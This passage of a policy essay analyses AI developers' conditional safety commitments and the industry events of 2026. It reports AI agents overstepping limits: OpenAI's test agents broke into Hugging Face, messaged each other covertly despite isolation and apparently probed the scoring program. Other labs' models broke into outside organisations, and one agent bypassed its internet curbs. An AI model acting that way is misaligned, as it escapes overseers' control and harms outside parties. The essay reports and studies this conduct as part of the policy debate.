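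The word "every" makes the second commitment's condition hard to meet. As an invented example, if four competitors have such models and each independently has a 70% chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all four have them is 0.7⁴, or 24%. At 90% each, it is still only 66%. Anthropic must also have strong evidence about each competitor, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a commitment applies. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an independent blogger made a similar complaint about a separate pledge of June 2026, in which Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did. He wrote that the company would never have to keep that pledge because one rival would always refuse.

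Two companies could also keep promises like the second one and still be careless. If each promises to adopt strong measures once it has strong evidence that the other has them, and neither moves first, neither will ever get that evidence. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model, one company may have to invest first to get the other to invest. A conditional promise is therefore most useful when the company also maintains some safeguards whatever happens. Anthropic has such a minimum for known types of weapon, but a much weaker one for automated research.

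Anthropic also states that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had always been free to pause in any circumstances and was only making this clearer. The policy therefore allows caution, but it doesn't require a pause in these cases, so rivals and the public can't rely on the company to pause.

These conditions may already have been met. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. That estimate is almost exactly at the policy's threshold, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already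 crossed the threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

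Reports of Anthropic's own position changed while it was going public. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* described an amended filing in which Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold and was considering changes to the policy to preserve human control. Later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of other outlets' reports, gave the wording as "has met". Techkoll is weak evidence, but if it is right, the first two commitments could now apply. Whether they require anything depends on how close and how careful Anthropic's rivals are.

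### Pleading a rival's danger

Anthropic's new policy is more complicated than some newspaper accounts made it sound. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy does not explicitly permit Anthropic to continue in that case, and it puts conditions on the argument that a model adds little to a danger rivals have already created.

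Anthropic calls this argument marginal risk analysis. It promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the addition to the total is small. If risk across the industry is high and the company relies partly on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, it must explain four things in its Risk Report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
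- how the comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The last requirement makes the excuse harder to use, because a company that points to its rivals' risk must also show that it has tried to reduce that risk. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must both approve. The trust's independence is limited, since Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as allowing its founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a comparison with rivals has played a major part, which weakens the approval requirement.

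### The defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original commitments, argued for the rewrite. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Karnofsky thinks that the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better.

Anthropic's own records give him some support. In 2024 the company replaced a rule requiring comprehensive tests every three months, because the rule had led staff to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. It later dropped its detailed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid. A company can't know in 2023 which controls a 2027 model will need, and if it promises the wrong ones, it must either waste effort on them or break its promise.

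But these examples only support flexibility about methods. The most important thing Anthropic gave up was its promise to hold a model back until the risk was acceptable, and that promise already left the company free to choose how to reduce the risk. The case for dropping it rests on the collective-action argument, and a better way of testing models does not strengthen that argument.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke any promise in practice. He still thought the company had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make coordination harder between developers and with governments. Anthropic can release itself from a voluntary policy, but it can't reverse decisions that others made based on it. An engineer may have joined the company because of the 2023 promise, for example, or a legislator may have held back a law.

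The loss of trust also weakens the argument for the new policy. A commitment that depends on what competitors do is supposed to reassure rivals that taking care won't put them at a disadvantage. A rival that has watched Anthropic withdraw one promise under competitive pressure will reasonably trust the next one less. In the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, one team's commitment to safety makes its rival safer only if the rival is sure the team can't go back on it.

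In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. His most serious criticism concerns the industry recommendations, which Anthropic describes as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. By that standard, no developer, including Anthropic, is doing enough if it does less. He reports the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations, at least while it leads. Anthropic's first commitment partly addresses this concern while the company has a clear lead, but the policy doesn't address it when rivals are close.

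### Does the total justify promising less?

Society should care about the total risk, and the risk from a developer's own systems is part of that total. If nothing else changes, reducing it nearly always helps. To justify promising less, a developer has to show that keeping the stricter promise would increase the danger from others.

The four developers in the earlier example have risks of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, for a combined risk of 17.05%. Suppose the 2% developer could cut its risk to 0.5% by pausing for six months. If its rivals' behaviour doesn't change, the combined risk falls to 15.78%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the other three developers' combined risk from about 15.4% to above 16.6%.

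Such a rise is possible, because the developer's published research may keep its rivals' risk down, or its customers may move to the 10% company and pay for a larger model there. But a company can stop training a model without closing its safety laboratory. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, it continued small-scale research and moved staff into safety work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The claim that a developer loses its ability to do safety research when it pauses is therefore much more plausible for a two-year pause than for a six-week one.

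The total-risk argument is strongest for misuse. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's badly protected model, strengthening the safeguards on a better-protected one may protect nobody, as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link case. The same is true of theft if a rival's equally capable model is easier to steal. The argument doesn't hold for models that escape control, because each is a separate source of danger and a rival's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's model less likely to fail. It could therefore excuse a weaker promise on the first of the three recommended conclusions about automated research, but hardly on the third, yet Anthropic doesn't guarantee any of them.

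Even for misuse, the argument breaks down if every developer uses it. In the earlier weakest-link example, the four safeguards would delay an attacker by 9, 9, 9 and 3 weeks. The first three developers might each cut theirs to 4 weeks without making the public less safe at the time, because the attacker would use the fourth model anyway. But if the fourth developer then improved its safeguards to 9 weeks, the public would have only 4 weeks of protection instead of 9, because the other three developers' cuts would still be in place.

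If the weighting claim is right, the excuse is even weaker. Even with a modest weight of 2, the 2% developer in the example could reasonably refuse to pause only if it expected the pause to add at least about 2.5 percentage points to its rivals' risk, rather than 1.3. The developer also can't appeal to Murphy's principle, which covers only duties to help.

The argument still supports an exception. A developer could promise to hold back a dangerous model unless it can show people with no stake in the launch that doing so would increase the total risk. The footnote in the older policy was closer to this than the 2026 version is, though it had no outside check. The 2026 version requires the company to wait only when certain facts about its rivals are clear, so the company need not wait if it doesn't know them.

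### Conditions at other companies

OpenAI put a very different condition in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of its principles. It feared that a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people) would leave no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

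OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is the most generous any leading developer has made about a competitor. In the race model, a company willing to help the winner has little enmity, so it has less reason to cut safety in order to win. But OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and would itself judge whether a competitor shared its values. A company that thinks it is the most responsible in the field could conclude that no rival qualifies for its help.

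In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI also considered careless rivals. It would require sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking, and during the development of a model with "Critical" capability. If another developer released a model this dangerous without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, but only if three conditions held:

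- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI would publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's, and it would share information to support that claim.

OpenAI first had to confirm that the rival had done this. Under its policy, unlike Anthropic's newer one, the strict rule applies unless the company establishes the facts that exempt it from that rule. The third condition also prevents an outright race to the bottom, though it would allow the cut from 9 weeks to 4 in the example above. A duty to restore the safeguards once the rival had improved would close that gap.

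A year earlier, Google DeepMind had taken a position closer to Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it called the safety of frontier AI a global public good. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because, it said, they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike Anthropic, it didn't describe situations in which it would be bound to act.

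| Developer and date | Promises about its own systems | Common measures promised | Conditions tied to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Keep up its present weapons safeguards, pursue its listed plans and publish Risk Reports every three to six months | Promote its industry recommendations through example, research and lobbying | Must delay a highly capable model until it is safe enough if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close rivals are demonstrably careful |
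| OpenAI (Charter 2018, framework 2025) | Put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a "High" model and while developing a "Critical" one | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to general intelligence, and assist it | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Test models for critical capabilities, and review the safety case before releasing one that has them | Aim to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public | May adopt some safeguards only if others do |

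In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable one of the catastrophes it listed, if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival's model already enables the same catastrophe, Meta's may no longer do so uniquely, and the company could continue development without mentioning a competitor.

xAI set numerical limits in August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a standard test of honesty. These limits don't depend on what rivals do, and an outsider can check them more easily than a "strong argument". They also show that an unconditional promise can be undemanding, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Developers revise such documents often, and a clause written in 2025 may have changed since.

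### The Race to the Top

All of these conditions concern the harm that careless rivals can do to a careful company's plans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a careful company can also influence its rivals for the better. He calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In his account, other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry, and its responsible practices attract good staff, which encourages competitors to match those practices.

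When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, recruitment is another way own-system safety can serve as a common measure.

His evidence is his own observations, which reflect well on the company he runs. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about it. The history of the policies is better evidence. Mowshowitz, though a critic, credits Anthropic's original policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with giving California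 and New York an idea that they later put into law.

If Anthropic's example influences other developers that much, they will probably also copy its decision to promise less. They can now ask why they should bind themselves when the developer best known for caution won't. Anthropic can't easily claim both that its good practices raise everyone's standards and that its conditional promises affect only itself.

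Amodei says he doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits, though, that being ahead speeds up the field as well as giving a company more influence. Mowshowitz builds his main objection on this admission, arguing that Anthropic's lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so in his view rivals who matched both its pace and its safety would be faster but still not safe.

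Whether a leading company's good example outweighs the pressure its lead puts on rivals depends on the size of each effect. Suppose rivals have a combined risk of 15%, and the example would cut it by a fifth, to 12%. If the pressure also raises the remaining risk by a quarter, the total returns to 15%. Nobody has measured either effect. In Gan's model, two racing developers slowed down only modestly when a third did, which gives some reason to doubt that restraint spreads easily, but the model doesn't include recruits, customers or published safety methods.

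A company could also set an example without leading. If it cut its rivals' risk by only 12% from second place but added no pressure, the figure would fall to 13.2%, which is lower than when the company led in the example. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead. Yet Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin attributes to Anthropic the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's footnote is right, that remark is too strong, and wanting to influence rivals doesn't by itself justify staying ahead of them.

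## What developers did in 2026

Developers wrote most of these policies for future dangers. In the second half of 2026, several developers faced present dangers and had to decide how quickly to warn their rivals and how much to slow down while others carried on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, according to a list of the year's incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

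OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

OpenAI's own models caused the damage without any customer misusing them. No rival's carelessness contributed, so OpenAI could not excuse the harm by pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards.

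In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI also said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy models, published theirs. Any developer that runs hundreds of agents at once can use these reports to look for hidden channels between its own agents.

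Publishing showed customers how badly OpenAI's containment had failed and gave anyone who wanted to sue an account of the facts. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI probably couldn't have stayed silent for long.

Anthropic soon paused some training too, for several weeks, on unreleased models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. It followed two incidents with Anthropic's own models, so OpenAI's example may have had little influence on the decision.

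Anthropic also moved teams to other work during the pause, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The priority claim requires this kind of stopping rule.

### Accidents during testing

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The dates below come from KTVU, with two exceptions. Anadolu Agency dates Anthropic's first accident to April, and OpenAI gave the date of the July attack in its technical report.

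| Developer | Whom its models broke into | When it happened | When the developer made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July |
| Meta | One company | Unclear | 5 August |

Google waited longest, about four months, and made its accidents public only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them.

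If Google had recognised the problem by the end of May and warned the other developers on 1 June, they would have had 40 days before the attack on Hugging Face to check whether their own tests could reach the internet. Checking would probably have helped Meta and Anthropic most. Meta blamed an error in the set-up of a test that Irregular, a security company, was running for it, and Axios reported that an outside company's faulty set-up had also given one of Anthropic's tests internet access. The warning would have come too late to prevent Anthropic's accidents in April, but it might have helped the company find them sooner.

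It is less clear that a warning would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents worked together and used a previously unknown software flaw, so a routine check of the test's internet connection might not have stopped them.

The public record also doesn't establish that Google withheld a warning. KTVU reports the month of the accidents but not when Google's staff noticed them. They may have noticed only later, as happened at Anthropic, which found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Google may also have told other members of the Frontier Model Forum privately, under the 2025 information-sharing agreement. But Anthropic's announcement on 30 July gave Google strong reason to search its own records, and Google didn't disclose the accidents publicly for another seven weeks.

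Such a warning might take one page, and rivals would learn almost nothing about the model from it except that it can hack, which they would already assume. Putting its own systems' safety first does not excuse a developer from sending the warning. A testing company with several clients could also pass it on, if its contracts allowed.

All four developers harmed outsiders while doing safety work on their own systems. Häggström had warned that testing is itself risky, and in 2026 it harmed companies that had no part in the tests. More testing by each developer will not always make the public safer unless containment also improves. Developers can learn a lot about containment from one another's accidents.

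### The call to slow down together

Some of the developers' employees had asked for a slower pace before their employers did. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic joined a public call for a slowdown in July. By the start of September, people across the industry were signing the letter "Pacing the Frontier".

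On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators, who are outside experts, the same access as employees. He also proposed that democratic governments and companies jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek agreements with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour after publication and Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

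Musk's and Hassabis's posts did not commit their companies to anything. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This response was quicker than most of the formal models would have predicted, though a promise to admit evaluators requires a company to give up much less than a promise to stop training.

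Altman went further a few days later. In a statement summarised in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He hoped other companies would develop the idea. He also said companies needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to start. He was right about safety cases and evaluators, since a company can adopt either without an agreement with a rival. But competition law remains a reason to hesitate over a joint pause.

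OpenAI also promised in September to work with other developers, with or without government support, on voluntary standards, including standards for when development should slow or stop. It said that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough, even though it had good reason to concentrate on fixing its own systems.

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. On 28 September it also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns.

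On the same day, Transluce, a research laboratory, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to them. When outsiders can't trace an attack, the developer may be the only one who can, by searching its own logs. Offering to search them whenever a victim asks would be a useful way to reduce shared risk, and a developer could do it without other developers' cooperation.

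OpenAI has said that the September pause hurt its competitive position, but has not given a figure. Its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Companies train models well before releasing them, so these launches are weak evidence of how fast either company was training that month. But neither held back a product to match OpenAI's restraint, which is roughly what Gan's model predicts.

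The only joint step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Like Responsible Care in its early years, the accord has no penalty for members that perform poorly, though it does include an outside check, which Responsible Care then lacked.

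Many people suspected the companies' motives. That Saturday night, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know that this was another attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulations to benefit itself. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley also worried that a slowdown the leading companies arranged among themselves could freeze their lead over everyone else.

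The charge fits some of the September measures better than others. When OpenAI paused alone, it gave its competitors time to catch up instead of preserving its lead. A joint agreement among the leading developers could have the effect that Sacks and Gurley fear, so it would need the same limits as a safe harbour from competition law. Having someone other than the leading developers write the tests would also help.

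### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. The company said it couldn't make all its safety evidence public, because some would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It said it would instead show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

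Anthropic gave six employees of the outside evaluator METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material.

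Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval first. CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what reviewers could say, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

The first result appeared three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions, including its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers.

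That justification is hard to assess because it may be both self-interested and right. A method that speeds up research is very valuable to Anthropic and would be dangerous in the hands of careless rivals, so keeping it secret protects both the company and the public. Readers of the report can't tell how much of the redacted evidence was of this kind. But METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

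In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them when they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that without this threat the industry comes to control the monitoring.

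Karpf's main example is money. He expects an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic engineers and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, to apply for a job at Anthropic sooner or later. If the company's backers paid her as much as the engineers, she would depend on those backers in another way. He compared the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until the energy company collapsed. Critics have also pointed to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic.

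METR's conduct so far doesn't look like that of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. METR disclosed that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence, and it estimated that the company was almost exactly at a danger threshold in Anthropic's policy. An evaluator serving Anthropic's interests would have had reasons to soften both findings. But investors may also have liked to hear that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, two weeks before the company went public.

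Karpf's argument about power is stronger. METR can publish a complaint but can't stop a training run, and Anthropic, which chose METR, could end the arrangement. INPO's inspectors couldn't close Peach Bottom by themselves either. Amodei now partly agrees with Karpf. By November he was asking for government authority to block unsafe models, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

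Mowshowitz called the evaluator pledges an excellent commitment but thinks developers have not fully kept them. Even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect, which makes giving full access a burden. A law setting the terms of access would therefore help willing companies too, because they could open their records knowing that their rivals had to do the same.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

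On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company first wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no security incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

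Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Reuters doesn't report how many of the issues were serious, so the total alone is little evidence of how much security improved. Still, better protection of model weights reduces shared risk as well as Anthropic's own.

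The delay went further than Anthropic's policy clearly required, since the company did not announce that either condition for a compulsory delay applied. The day before, the critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) had estimated that Anthropic might end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety. If its current lead is also that short, a six-week delay would more than use it up.

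Some people doubted the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches made a similar point. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its preparations are good enough.

Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is the one good piece of evidence that the company did change its schedule. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect model weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. METR's staff could provide better evidence by inspecting the original plans and computing records. They could confirm the dates without revealing anything about the model.

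It is also hard to measure how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that earn money now arrived on schedule. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced the delay. Some of that rise may have come from funds that had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic probably lost more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had likely used up much of a lead of several months.

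OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore partly met Sacks's dare. OpenAI paused and Anthropic delayed, both without waiting for a law. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay, because OpenAI had just lost control of an agent and had its own reasons to stop. Anthropic says no incident forced it to delay.

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The policy aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance. Amodei described the wait as an experiment, said the company may lengthen it, and suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days.

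A 14-day wait would do little to restrain a fast developer. If each model is essential for building the next, then in the extreme case where training takes no time, a company could still go through 26 generations of models in a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. If training takes 90 days, a company with no wait completes about four generations a year. A 14-day wait reduces this to about 3.5, and a 90-day wait to two. The 14-day wait is useful mainly as a trial, to find out whether a company can keep its newest model out of some research and how much it loses by doing so.

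Anthropic will do much less alone than it asks the law to require of everybody. Its position is similar to that of Sinnott-Armstrong's campaigning Sunday driver, but it has a better defence. If it waited longer alone, it would fall behind rivals who don't wait, whereas a law would make them all wait. But if the newest model is dangerous, it is dangerous during days 15 to 90 whatever rivals do. The defence therefore depends on how far Anthropic would fall behind, which its own experiment could help to show if it publishes the results.

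### What OpenAI and Google said the same day

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a set of changing limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and gave the September pause as an example.

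This is a real difficulty, because in the models of Kunreuther and Heal and of Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's restraint also depends on what it can expect or observe its rivals doing. But OpenAI has ways to find out what its rivals are doing, and its uncertainty is a reason to use them. METR has investigated incidents or progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies allowed it, METR could tell each whether the other met an agreed standard without revealing any methods, much as INPO does with its grades.

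OpenAI also began to publish its models' perplexity over time, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *pₙ* to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁*p*₂…*pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

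Two companies can compare perplexity scores only if they use the same text and count words or word fragments in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity can fail to show that the model has passed a danger threshold. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, and to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

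Constantin points out larger gaps in OpenAI's post, which doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies observed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Rivals can therefore agree with the proposal without changing anything they do.

Google sent a different message that day. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He said Google's recent models were better because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors, and that Google would keep people in charge of the process because of the danger of losing control. Google had released four new Gemini models in recent months, including one in November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are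 improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Its parent company expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure.

These remarks are compatible with careful work on Google's own systems, but they are harder to reconcile with Hassabis's approval of Amodei's essay eleven weeks earlier. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that Saturday to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced pauses or delays to training, while Google has described how it is speeding up.

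### Whether slowing down is enough

Amodei's five principles for a law are stricter than anything his company has done alone. As Common Dreams summarises them, developers would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could then block them. Developers would also let evaluators work inside their companies, wait before using new models to build successors, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable in court even when they comply with the law.

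Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks this is far too little. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause in advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders compared the industry to a car racing towards a cliff and said the driver should brake instead of easing off the accelerator.

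Amodei gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason concerns a pause by one country and has much less force against an agreement that includes China, so Mowshowitz asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The third reason is the most important, but the events of 2026 give it little support because four leading developers had failed to contain their models even in tests.

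Other critics doubt the method. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods too short and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic above supports his objection to a 14-day wait. A 90-day wait would limit the number of generations, but each could still be a bigger jump than the last. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models case by case, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will later be able to do. They fear that companies would continue to act dangerously, but with official approval.

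Casar's criticism is fair as a judgement on what the developers have done so far. A six-week delay and a two-week wait fall far short of the pause he wants. No single company could impose that pause on its rivals, but it could support a law that would bind it as well as them. Anthropic's reported record on legislation is more damaging than the shortness of its delay. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy organisation LawAI, says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

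Bullock liked Amodei's essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. To give the company a chance to prove him wrong, he proposed that someone write the federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Lobbying for it would not take engineers away from securing the next model, so Anthropic cannot cite the safety of its own systems as a reason for delay.
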